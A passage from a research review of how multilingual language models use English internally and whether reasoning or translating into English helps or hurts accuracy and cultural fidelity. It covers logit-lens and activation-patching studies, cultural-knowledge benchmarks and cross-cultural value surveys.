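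Training can also fill a trace with text that is easy to read but uninformative. In 84.8% of the traces that Jinnai examined, the Japanese-reasoning model began with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai attributes this to the reward, which required a minimum length that the question made easier to reach.

*ReasonXL* (2026) argues for training models to reason in the user's language so that people can inspect the reasoning directly. The model could instead reason in English and have the trace translated afterwards, which would avoid that training. Translation would not change the answer, and in the pen-pal problem a faithful Hindi translation would still contain the mistake, so a Hindi speaker could find it. It is unclear whether people would read such traces. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed users want reasoning in their own language and did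 not ask any.

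## Do models route other languages through English internally?

The evidence suggests that models process all languages in one shared internal space, and they probably don't translate questions into English first. In models trained mostly on English text, concepts in this space seem to lie closest to English words. The strength of this bias toward English depends on the model and on how researchers measure it.

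An internal English route would help explain why visible English improves answers. Mukherjee and colleagues, whose agents translate tasks into English, describe this translation as the outward counterpart of such a route. An internal route would also mean that English can shape an answer even when the prompt contains no English.

### The logit lens

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, the token's hidden state. Each layer then adds something to that state, based on the states of this token and the ones before it. If $h^{(j)}$ is a token's state after layer $j$, then

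$$h^{(j)} = h^{(j-1)} + \Delta^{(j)}$$

where $\Delta^{(j)}$ is what the layer adds. The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each state. After the last layer, the model compares the state with one stored vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The state has the same length after every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying this last step early. That is the logit lens. For layer $j$, it gives

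$$P_j(t) = \frac{e^{\,u_t \cdot h^{(j)}}}{\sum_s e^{\,u_s \cdot h^{(j)}}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. (In practice the state first goes through the model's usual final rescaling.) The result is a guess at what the model would write if it stopped at layer $j$.

If a prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and ends with "fleur" and an open quotation mark, the correct continuation is 花, the Chinese for "flower". In the middle layers of Llama 2, the lens ranks the English word "flower" first, although the prompt contains no English. If "flower" scores 3 points higher than 花 at one of those layers, the lens makes it $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely. Near the end 花 overtakes "flower", and it ranks first at the last layer.

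### Llama 2 and the English detour

The example comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic test of the idea. The researchers used three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta trained on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. To tell the language of a predicted token, they picked 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. The models had to translate a word into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. The researchers also ran the tests in German, French and Russian.

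The translation and gap-filling tasks showed the same pattern in all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it only near the end.

In the largest model, predictions in layers 1 to 40 were close to random, with an entropy of about 14 bits. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, and an even spread over all 32,000 tokens would give 15 bits. In layers 41 to 70, entropy fell to one or two bits, equivalent to an even spread over two to four tokens. English was more probable than Chinese in these layers, and Chinese was more probable in the last ten.

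Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 work in a "concept space" that leans towards English, rather than translating into English. In their account, the state for a flower lies near the words for a flower in every language, but nearest to the English one because the model was trained on so much English. The lens shows only the part of a state that lines up with the vectors for words, and by their measure that part stayed small until about layer 70. The rest can hold information about context, meaning and the language to write in.

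The tokenizer may also cause part of the detour through English. When the model only had to repeat a word, the probability of Chinese rose together with that of English, whereas in the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour is weaker when the model has a single token for the word.

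### Content words and grammar words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences rather than single words. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared under the logit lens. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not. In general, nouns and verbs often passed through English and grammar words seldom did, at least in Llama and in Cohere's Aya 23.

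The share of words routed through English varied a lot between models. In Mandarin, it was 71% for Google's Gemma 2, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama 3.1 and 41% for Aya 23. Schut and colleagues list one training language for Gemma, five for Mixtral, eight for Llama and 23 for Aya, and only Aya's list includes Mandarin. They also suggest that smaller models may use English more, but Aya has half as many weights as Llama and used it less. The range of training languages seems to be the better explanation, although four models are too few to settle it.

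Their second experiment changed the states. A steering vector is a difference between two states, for example

$$v = h(\text{love}) - h(\text{hate})$$

and adding it to a model's state while it writes pushes the text towards love. Schut and colleagues made such vectors from sentences in five languages and used them to bring a given topic into new sentences. Vectors made from English worked best, even better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in.

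They conclude that the models make their main decisions in a space centred on English. The steering result counts against a perfectly neutral space, where vectors from all languages should work about equally well. But it could also mean that the model represents English sentences more cleanly, so that a vector made from them contains less noise. They also found that a fact such as Canada's capital sits in similar layers whatever the language, and that blending the states for an English and a Dutch version of the question mostly left the answer correct. These findings point to representations shared between languages as much as to representations centred on English.

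### How much depends on the probe

A probe is any method for reading information out of a hidden state, and the logit lens is one of several. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three probes to the same states, using up to 12 models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One test used exam questions in ten non-English languages. For the two probes that were lens methods, they had the model write short continuations from its middle layers and ran a language detector on the text.

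| Probe | What it measures | Result on the exam questions | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | What the model would write if it stopped at this layer | Much more English than the other two | Towards English, whose words stay easy to read out |
| Tuned lens | The same, after a correction learned for each layer | Mostly the language of the question | Towards the final output, which the correction learns to predict |
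| Cluster model | Which language's typical states this state resembles | Mostly the language of the question, with little English | Towards the language of the input |

The cluster model is a Gaussian mixture, which describes each language as a cloud of states and gives the probability that a new state belongs to each cloud. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would remove any English stage they were looking for. So a probe that finds little English isn't automatically the better one.

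Some of the earlier results held up. On tasks with fixed answers, like the flower example, Bayazit and colleagues again found that the English word competed strongly with the correct one in Llama 2, even when translating between two other languages. English competed less in Aya 23 and least in Apertus, a Swiss model built for many languages. This supports the link between English-heavy training and a bias toward English.

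The claim that the middle layers are mostly in English does not hold in general. In Llama 3.1, the logit lens still showed a lot of English at depths where the cluster model already favoured the language of the question. Under the cluster model, Aya 23 shifted markedly but temporarily towards English, Llama 2 shifted to a mixture of languages, and Apertus shifted almost entirely to languages other than English. The lens methods and the cluster model seldom gave the same leading language throughout the training of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the two models with public intermediate versions.

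Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe is right, because nobody can observe a latent language directly. They also didn't test any model as large as the biggest in the earlier studies. They do show that a state can read as English without resembling the states of English text.

### Changing the states instead of reading them

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that a probe can find information that the model never uses. Activation patching avoids this problem. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy the state at one layer from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes. If it does, the model was using whatever they copied.

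#### Language and concept

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the last token's state from the first run into the second. When they copied it at any layer up to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. Between layers 12 and 16, it wrote "limone", the Italian for lemon. From layer 17, it wrote "libro", the Italian for book. So the model settles the output language first and the concept a few layers later, and researchers can change one without the other.

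They next averaged the states for one concept from prompts in several languages and had the model translate the average. The model translated it better than a state from a single language, though the average should have been useless if each language stored its own version of the concept. The researchers also found this improvement in six other models, including Llama 2 70B, Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23.

This is good evidence against separate storage for each language, but it does not rule out routing through English. A model that first turned every word into English would also pass this test, because the researchers would then be averaging several copies of the same English word.

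#### Word order

Word order distinguishes these possibilities better. French puts "red" after "apple", while German and English put it before. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT, a small model whose training text had no dominant language. When Llama translated the German for "the red apple" into French, the logit lens showed the English word "apple" in the middle layers where an English sentence would have "red". When it translated from French to German, the English adjective came first. The words were English but already in the target language's order, so the model was not working from an English sentence. The researchers call English a conceptual anchor rather than a syntactic one.

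Patching gave the same sequence. They copied states from a run that should produce "red chair" in Dutch into a run that should produce "green car" in French. From layer 14, the next word became "verte" (French for green), because the Dutch adjective-first order now applied. It became the Dutch word for green from layer 17 and the Dutch word for red from layer 19. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, word order changed first, then language, then meaning. The effect on word order alone was small, raising the probability of the matching word by at most 10 points, and was close to zero in mGPT. mGPT also showed no English in its middle layers, which again links the English stage to training.

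#### A default to English

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used pairs of translations of the same sentence, one the model does well (such as Hindi to English) and one it does badly (such as Kashmiri to Chinese). They copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they also copied the state from a good translation of a different sentence.

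In Gemma 3 4B, copying at layer 16 made the model write in English, and a state from the wrong sentence did this just as well as one from the right sentence. The copied signal therefore had nothing to do with the content. One layer later the content mattered. On reading questions that the model had got wrong in the weaker language, copying the state for the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while a state from another question left it at about 26%, which is chance. Two other models showed the same order:

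| Model | Layers | English appears | Content appears | Exact target language appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer interpret this as a default to English, which the model later replaces with the language it needs. But the good runs that produced the switch were translations into English, so the experiment directly shows only that a signal to write English takes hold earlier than a signal to write most other languages. The last column is the weakest, since it comes from distinguishing Norwegian from Swedish and Ukrainian from Russian. In Gemma, copying a state changed the language of at most 12% of those outputs.

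The order also conflicts with the other two studies, in which the output language came before the meaning. The tasks differ, and Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the reverse of their own order. The order of the stages is therefore uncertain, but researchers in all three studies could change the output language without changing the content.

#### Training without English

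If the shared space were a product of English, a model that never saw English should lack it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models of 12 layers on mixtures in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained another on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They then split the models' computations into features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text, and scored how evenly each feature responds across languages:

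$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's responses that come from language $l$. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one that responds equally to every language gets the highest score.

In all the mixtures, the score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6, so languages can share features in the middle layers without English. These models are tiny, with about 178 million weights, and the score measures only whether languages share features, not whether those features are closer to one language than to another.

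The intermediate word is not always a translation. He, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Pivots Enable Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, found that OLMo 7B translated the English "biology" directly into Chinese, but passed through a token for "lung" when translating "bronchitis". Direct translation was somewhat more common for pairs of words that often occur in the same training documents. The model seems to search among related concepts, using nearby words when it has no direct link.

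### Alignment with English and performance

If models pivot through English, they should do best in the languages they represent most like English. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 44 languages, using Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. It tried 27 ways of scoring cross-lingual alignment. In experiments by Philippy and colleagues, alignment was the property that best predicted which demonstrations help.

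Alignment with English predicted how well a model did in a language. The best alignment score for each model correlated with accuracy at 0.70 to 0.97 on reading questions and 0.68 to 0.97 on sorting texts by topic. These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, since they are the best of many.

Translation is the more revealing test because it involves two languages. If a model translates from Thai into Czech directly, what should matter is how well Thai aligns with Czech. If it goes through English, what should matter is how well each of them aligns with English. Al Ali and colleagues gave the three alignments weights and looked for the mixture

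$$\alpha\, A_{\text{source, English}} + \beta\, A_{\text{English, target}} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\, A_{\text{source, target}}$$

that best predicted translation quality. The direct alignment got a weight at or near zero, so knowing it added almost nothing once the two alignments with English were in. For seven pairs of closely related languages the result reversed, and the direct alignment got at least 84% of the weight.

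The main result is weaker evidence for an English pivot than they take it to be, because a language's alignment with English is close to a general measure of how well a model knows that language. In Qwen3, a language's alignment with English nearly always correlated strongly (up to 0.996) with its average alignment with the other languages. A model that knows Thai and Czech well will translate well between them by any internal route, so their alignments with English would predict translation quality even if English played no part. The reversal for related languages is more interesting because proficiency alone wouldn't produce it, but it rests on 14 data points, and shared vocabulary may have influenced the scores.

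### Working out an answer before writing it

Reasoning models sometimes have the answer to a maths problem before they have written the steps. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured this hidden reasoning in the eleven MGSM languages, using distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They forced each trace into the language of the question, cut it off after some fraction $r$, and asked for the answer at once. Their score is

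$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

where $a(r)$ is the share of problems that the model solves from the shortened trace, and $g(r)$ is the share of those in which the answer already stood in the visible part. A high score means that the model often knew the answer before writing it.

On MGSM, the version with 32 billion weights scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On the AIME contest problems it scored 0.06 in English and no more than 0.04 in any other language, so the model needs the written steps on hard problems. Some of the MGSM score comes from memorization. When the researchers changed one number in problems that the models had solved without written steps, the models still gave the old answer about a third of the time if they again had to answer without them.

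Liu and colleagues then looked for signs that the model routes other languages through English. Under the logit lens, the correct answer rose in the ranking across the layers in much the same way in every language. This shows a common process, but because the answers are numbers, it can't show whether that process goes through English. They also compared the model's internal states for each question with those for its English version. German, Chinese and other high-resource languages stayed close to English whether or not the model answered correctly. Thai was closer when the model answered correctly, and Swahili was further away in both cases.

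They describe this as a pathway centred on English, which holds best for languages the model already knows well. This pattern fits poorly with internal translation. If the model translated a Swahili problem into English and solved it there, its states should end up near the English ones, at least when it succeeded. The evidence is not decisive, because the Swahili trace itself pushes the states apart, but it suggests that Swahili gets the least help from whatever the model learned in English.

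### Translation, a neutral space or a tilted one

Translation into English is the least likely of the three accounts. The word order in the middle layers already follows the target language, intermediate words are sometimes not translations, and small models form a shared space in their middle layers without any English. A fully neutral space doesn't fit the larger English-heavy models, in which English words surface first, English steering vectors work best and the signal to write English takes hold early. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) describes the evidence on language-neutral representations as mixed, and a shared space that tilts towards English would produce such a mixture. The tilt is slight or absent in mGPT and Apertus.

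The two accounts also lead to different predictions about prompts. If models translate into English internally, a user who translates the prompt first would mostly duplicate that step, and would gain only when their translation was better than the model's. Models should then fail on mostly the same questions whether they reason in English or in the user's language. If models instead work in a language-neutral space, English would help only when the model reads and writes it better than the user's language.

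If a model's internal space is tilted toward English, the gain from using English should be largest in languages the model represents poorly, and it should shrink as training becomes more balanced. Other languages with plenty of training text should also work nearly as well as bridges. Prompting results fit this account. Translating questions into English helped DeepSeek-v3.1 far more in Yoruba than in Spanish, and Qwen3-32B reasoned almost as accurately in Chinese as in English. But they don't prove it, because a model with a neutral space and uneven language skills would show much the same pattern.

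The two accounts differ more clearly on the native route. If the space is neutral, a prompt with no English in it should produce an answer that doesn't lean towards English, except through what the model happens to know. If the space is tilted towards English, the answer could still lean that way, and removing English from the prompt would not correct it.

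## Does working in English cost accuracy on questions about other cultures?

Working in English often lowers accuracy on questions about other cultures, but mainly for strong models. Models that read the user's language well tend to answer questions about local customs, food and history more accurately in that language than in English, while models that read it badly usually do better in English, as they do in maths. Models get many cultural questions wrong in any language because they never learned the answers.

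The evidence below covers questions with a right answer, such as what people avoid during a festival or which document a public office requires. Questions about values need different tests because they have no answer key.

### Translation loss and recall loss

Using English as a bridge can reduce accuracy in two ways. In translation loss, the English version of the question leaves out a detail that the answer depends on. In recall loss, the question keeps its meaning, but the model recalls less of the relevant knowledge when it works in English.

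*PerCul* (2025), a test built from stories about Persian culture, gives an example of detail lost in translation. Persian has distinct terms for what English calls a sugar bowl, and they all became "sugar bowl" in translation, so a reader of the English can't tell which one the story meant. *From Words to Worlds* (2026), which classifies errors in translations of cultural text, calls this kind of loss neutralization, meaning that the general sense survives but the specific features become generic. The same loss can happen inside a model's reasoning, as in the pen-pal problem from *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*.

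*x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of recall loss. In one English question, the model must pick what people should avoid during the Ghost Festival in Chinese culture, and the options are dining out, getting a haircut, swimming and going out. Qwen3-32B reasoned in English and chose the haircut. A version of the same model that reasoned in Chinese linked the haircut taboo to New Year instead, and correctly chose swimming. Both versions read the same English question, so translation can't explain the difference. The model reasoning in English mentioned that swimming might be risky if spirits were near water but dropped the idea as uncertain, so it could recall the fact but didn't rely on it.

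*PerCul* also allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of loss. Among the translated stories it examined, about 19% had lost a nuance in an otherwise correct translation, and about 27% contained an error because English had no equivalent. In the other 54%, the translation was accurate but the model still answered wrongly. Some of those failures may be recall loss, and others may come from questions the model could not have answered whether or not it worked in English.

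### Letting a model choose its language of reasoning

Ye and colleagues wanted to change the language of a model's reasoning without teaching it new facts. They used Qwen3 in three sizes (4, 14 and 32 billion weights) and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote reasoning traces for 200 questions and translated those traces into 30 languages. The researchers then trained the model on its own translations until it could reason in any language named at the start of the trace.

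Next, each model reasoned in English and in one other language about the same training questions, which comprised 2,000 maths problems in ten languages and 4,413 questions about the cultures of 45 countries and regions. For the cultural questions, the other language was the one spoken in that culture, and GPT-5-mini marked each answer against a written description of the relevant custom. The researchers discarded ties and trained the model on the reasoning traces that led to the better answers. The resulting x1 models pick a language for each question, and they moved away from English most often where the original model had done badly.

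The researchers measured the net benefit of switching by counting the questions that the original model got wrong and x1 got right after a switch, then subtracting the reverse cases. On the MGSM maths problems, this benefit shrank as the models grew, because larger models perform more evenly across languages. The standard deviation of Qwen3's scores across ten languages was 17.0 points for the smallest version, 7.4 for the middle one and 4.7 for the largest. On two cultural tests, the net benefit was larger than in maths and stayed about the same at all three sizes. Ye and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not make English a full substitute for the language of the culture.

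The largest x1 model recalled fewer pieces of cultural knowledge per trace than the original model (3.0 compared with 3.6), but more of them were accurate (56.7% compared with 45.8%). The smaller models showed the same pattern, with the accurate share rising by about 6 points. GPT-5-mini counted a recalled statement as accurate if it judged the statement decisive for reaching the correct answer, not if the statement was true. So a larger share of what the x1 models recalled was relevant, but they did not necessarily recall fewer false statements.

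#### How much of the gain came from the language?

The scores on the full tests are harder to interpret. These models can also answer without writing a trace, and Ye and colleagues report results with and without one. The table shows how many points accuracy changed from each original model to its x1 version. CulturalBench has 1,696 questions about 45 regions, and FORK covers food customs in ten.

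| Model | CulturalBench, with reasoning | CulturalBench, without | FORK, with reasoning | FORK, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9 | −0.3 | +4.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +3.3 | +0.6 | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.7 | +1.7 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Distilled R1, 7B | +10.4 | +15.2 | +3.5 | +14.9 |
| Distilled R1, 8B | +3.7 | +16.1 | +2.2 | +19.2 |

If a model writes no reasoning, the language of its reasoning can't matter, so the gains in the "without" columns must come from something else in the training. Each model was trained on the better of its own answers to thousands of cultural questions, which probably improved its answers in any language. For the 4B and 14B versions of Qwen3, the gain appears only with reasoning, as expected if language is the cause. For the 32B version, the gain is just as large without reasoning. The claim that the advantage holds for larger models therefore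 depends on the count of switched questions, since the overall scores add little support. A control model, trained in the same way but always reasoning in English, would have helped to settle this.

The cultural questions in both tests are also in English, which makes them a good test of recall because nothing has to be translated before the model reads them. But the x1 models read a question in English, reasoned in a language such as Chinese, and answered in English, while a user in China would normally ask in Chinese. The study leaves out translation loss, so it can't show how much that user loses from an English bridge. Customs that are easy to describe in English are probably also the ones with the most English text about them, so the tests may understate the benefit of reasoning in the local language.

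The training data matters too. Training on maths, coding and logic lowered a Japanese-reasoning model's scores on cultural tests, so Jinnai suggested adding cultural material to that kind of training.

### Putting the question into English

*CulturALL* covers the case that x1 leaves out, with 2,610 practical questions in 14 languages, set in 51 countries and regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.48% of them correctly in the original languages and 36.40% in English translation. That is 211 fewer correct answers in English, far too large a difference to be due to chance.

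Translating the questions into English may lower accuracy by weakening the clues to which country a question is about. The question writers deliberately left out explicit hints, so a model often has to infer the country from the vocabulary, the institutions and the language itself. For example, a question in Chinese about choosing flowers for a festival in late August points to a festival in China, but the English version gives less reason to think of China. The researchers suggest this explanation but did not test it.

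The comparison of the two routes used only one model and one translator (GPT-4o), with web search switched on, so the quality of the search results may also have affected the outcome. *CARE* (2025) found that searches in the local language return better material on named things, opinions and a category it calls literacy. English searches were better for everyday norms, such as whether a Chinese cinema ticket shows when the film starts or when the trailers do. The paper's explanation is that local people seldom write down what everyone around them knows, while foreigners ask about it.

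*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on short questions about everyday life. Questions about China scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and questions about Indonesia scored 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. Questions about Iran scored 0.95 points lower in Persian, which the researchers attribute to models with little or no Persian training text. The scoring may slightly favour the local language, because the accepted answers came from local people and were then translated. A correct English answer could be marked wrong if, for example, it used another word for the same dish.

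#### MultiNRC by category

The questions that Fabbri and colleagues collected from native speakers give a more mixed result. When human translators put the cultural questions into English, all 14 models did worse on the French ones, most did slightly better on the Spanish ones, and the Chinese results split almost evenly. Averaged over all 319 cultural questions, the difference was close to zero. The large gains from English were on the Spanish and Chinese maths questions.

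Fabbri and colleagues also left the questions in the original language and asked the models to reason in English. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, compared with answering in the original language:

| Category | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and tradition | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Maths | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| Grammar and usage | −1.8 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
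| Wordplay and riddles | +0.2 | −1.2 | +1.7 |

Reasoning in English made almost no difference, even on puns that have no English equivalent. This may be because the models could still see the original question. It may also be because several of them are reasoning models, whose hidden traces were probably in English either way.

The 19.1-point gain on Spanish maths questions disappeared when the models translated the questions into English themselves. The human translators must have added something, probably cultural knowledge. One question, from Tijuana, gives the price of a fridge as "20 milagritos". A translator who knows the slang can write the amount in plain English, so the model does not have to work it out. Human translation can therefore add clues as well as lose them. Overall, the models' accuracy was 30.4% when they translated the questions themselves, compared with 31.5% in the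 original languages.

In some cases, English seemed to improve recall. One question describes a silver coin with a gold rim. OpenAI's o3 correctly identified it as a one-euro coin when asked in English, but said it was a two-euro coin when asked in French. Single cases like this are weak evidence, though, because the models were inconsistent. On average, a model answered both versions correctly for only about 35% of the questions it got right in at least one version.

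### Why the studies disagree

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, argue that a raw score mixes two things: how well a model handles a language, and how well it can reach cultural knowledge through that language. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages on multiple-choice questions of two kinds, culture-specific and culture-neutral. Each question appeared in English and in the local language. They then calculated

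$$\text{KnowledgeGap} = (\theta_{\text{specific, local}} - \theta_{\text{specific, English}}) - (\theta_{\text{neutral, local}} - \theta_{\text{neutral, English}})$$

where $\theta$ is a model's ability on a log-odds scale that allows for the difficulty of the questions. The second bracket measures the general handicap of working in the local language. If that handicap is the same on cultural questions, the result is zero.

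On neutral questions, models did better in English in almost every case, by 0.79 on average. With a gap of that size, a model that has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English has about a 51% chance in the local language. Results on cultural questions varied. Models did better in the local language for Chinese (by 0.48) and French (by 0.42), but English was better or roughly equal for most of the other languages. After the correction, models did better in the local language in 98% of cases.

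The correction probably exaggerates this advantage. The neutral questions were translated from English into the local languages, while the cultural questions came from local sources and were translated into English. Any harm from translation therefore lowers local-language scores on the neutral questions and English scores on the cultural ones, and both effects make the local language's corrected advantage look larger. Native speakers discarded poor translations of the cultural questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

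The uncorrected scores are safer evidence, at least for deciding whether to translate a question. Four leading models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered most cultural questions better in the local language by this measure, as did models made in the region concerned. Chinese models had an advantage of 1.07 in Chinese, compared with 0.28 for other models.

*Macaron* (2026) found less benefit from local languages. It tested models on matching questions in English and the local language, written by hand from templates. Models generally did as well or better in English, with Chinese nearly the only exception. The gap was close to zero for the strongest reasoning models and larger for weaker ones, which fits the idea that poor command of a language keeps a model from showing what it knows. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), which had models write out everyday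 cultural knowledge, also got the best results in English, even for Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. But when the researchers gave that knowledge back to models as examples, statements in the native language helped most, by 1.2 points on average.

These results are compatible with the break-even formula for translation. Cultural questions can lower both the share of questions that remain intact after translation and the model's accuracy in English, so English is worth using only if the model is even weaker in the local language. Liu and colleagues' exam results fit this, since translation helped Llama 2 but hurt Qwen and Yi on Chinese questions.

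### Knowledge the model never had

No choice of language can recover a fact that a model never learned. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, had native speakers write 1,064 short factual questions from local sources in 11 languages, and put them to 21 models in the original language. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 67.9% correctly, and the weakest two got 24.9%. These are failures on questions that nobody had translated into English. The researchers sorted the wrong answers by type:

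| Type of error | Share | A question of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Customs, beliefs and symbols | 47.3% | What is the Portuguese technique of embroidering velvet with gold and silver thread called? |
| Historical events and dates | 21.1% | Where and when did the first congress of Tver's rural doctors open? |
| Local terms and idioms | 19.0% | Which Brazilian idiom expresses anger? |
| Numbers, times and statistics | 6.6% | How many times does the gong sound at a Murut man's funeral? |
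| Expressions taken literally | 3.3% | Which Portuguese expression describes a quiet person? |
| Laws and institutions | 2.6% | Which article of French law makes benefit offices compare their data every month? |

Nearly half of the errors concern customs, beliefs and symbols. Typically a model named a nearby but wrong custom, often a more famous one. The shares depend partly on the mix of questions, though, because the researchers classified the errors largely by what each question asked for. That would also explain why the proportions were similar in all 21 models.

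Chen and colleagues then checked whether English would have helped. Translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5. Web search in the original language raised it to 25.9, and combining the two gave 25.8. Working in English therefore improved accuracy slightly in this test, but about three quarters of the answers were still wrong. The researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, which suggests that most of the missing facts are rare in English text. The models' reported confidence gives users little warning of these gaps. When the models reported more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time.

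*WikiOriginQA* (2026) tests models on questions based on Wikipedia articles in different languages. Models generally did better on topics that also had an English article, even when the questions were in the original language. *WikiOriginQA* concludes that a fact has to reach the English-speaking world for models to learn it reliably. The topics' fame could also explain the result, because a topic with an English article is probably better covered in every language.

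Ying and colleagues asked models questions in Spanish about everyday life in the United States and in Spain. Llama 3 8B scored 74.5 on the questions about the United States and 58.9 on the same kinds of question about Spain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, had almost no gap, scoring 82.0 and 81.0. Because both sets of questions were in Spanish, the language of the question can't explain Llama's gap, which more likely reflects what the model learned in training.

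## Does the bridge carry English-speaking values and habits into answers?

It can, but much of the bias towards English-speaking values is present even without a bridge. Models answer surveys about values more like Americans than like Chinese people, even when the whole prompt is in Chinese. Only a few experiments vary whether the model goes through English while keeping everything else the same. In those, reasoning in English changed moral verdicts, sometimes drastically, but did not consistently move them towards the views of English speakers.

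Moral judgments, opinions and choices of wording have no answer key, so the best available yardstick is what people who speak the language say.

### Telling the two effects apart

An experiment can separate the bridge effect from the base skew, which is present on every route, by asking the same model the same question by two routes, with nothing else changed. It then compares both answers with those of people who speak the language.

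Suppose the question, in Korean, is whether adults should consult their parents before changing jobs. Researchers put it to a model many times, with the reasoning in Korean in half the runs and in English in the other half. They also put it to samples of Korean and English speakers. These figures are invented:

| Who answers | Share saying yes |
|---|---|
| Korean speakers | 70% |
| English speakers | 30% |
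| Model, native route | 50% |
| Model, English route | 40% |

If $h$ is the share among Korean speakers, and $a_N$ and $a_E$ are the model's shares on the native and English routes, the error of the English route splits into two parts:

$$a_E - h = (a_N - h) + (a_E - a_N)$$

Here the total error splits as −30 = −20 − 10. Two thirds of it is base skew, which the user would get with no English in the prompt. Testing only the English route would make that route look responsible for all 30 points, while comparing only the two routes would miss the 20 points they share. The survey of Korean speakers is just as necessary, because it shows whether the shift increases the error. If only 35% of them had said yes, the same 10-point shift would have reduced the model's error from 15 points to 5.

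Translating the question as well changes two things at once, so a full experiment needs four conditions, one for each combination of question language and reasoning language. The researchers also have to check that the model reasoned in the language they asked for. Most studies measure either base skew or the effect of the question's language. Few compare routes directly on values or opinions, and none of those below also includes a representative survey of the speakers.

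### American answers from Chinese models

In an early study, *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2024), Naous and colleagues found that models working in Arabic, including models built for Arabic, favoured Western cultural items. Tao and colleagues (2024) attributed a similar bias in survey answers to the make-up of the training data, which implies that models built for other cultures should have different biases.

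*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten models made in China and ten made in the United States. The models rated 36 statements from a questionnaire on moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. They also rated how justifiable 19 acts from the World Values Survey are, including divorce and euthanasia. The researchers compared the pattern of ratings with those of about 1,000 Chinese and American respondents to the questionnaire and 5,000 to the survey, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

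All 20 models resembled American respondents more than Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and whether a model came from China changed that gap by only 0.03. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

The prompts asked only for a number, which left little room for an English chain of thought, so the skew the models showed in Chinese was mostly base skew. Putting the survey in Chinese helped a little. By the study's estimates, asking in a group's own language adds 0.042 to that group's similarity, so moving from English to Chinese narrows the gap by about 0.08, or roughly a quarter. On the moral questionnaire, the same calculation gives a reduction of a little under a fifth. Telling the model that it was Chinese had a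 similarly small effect.

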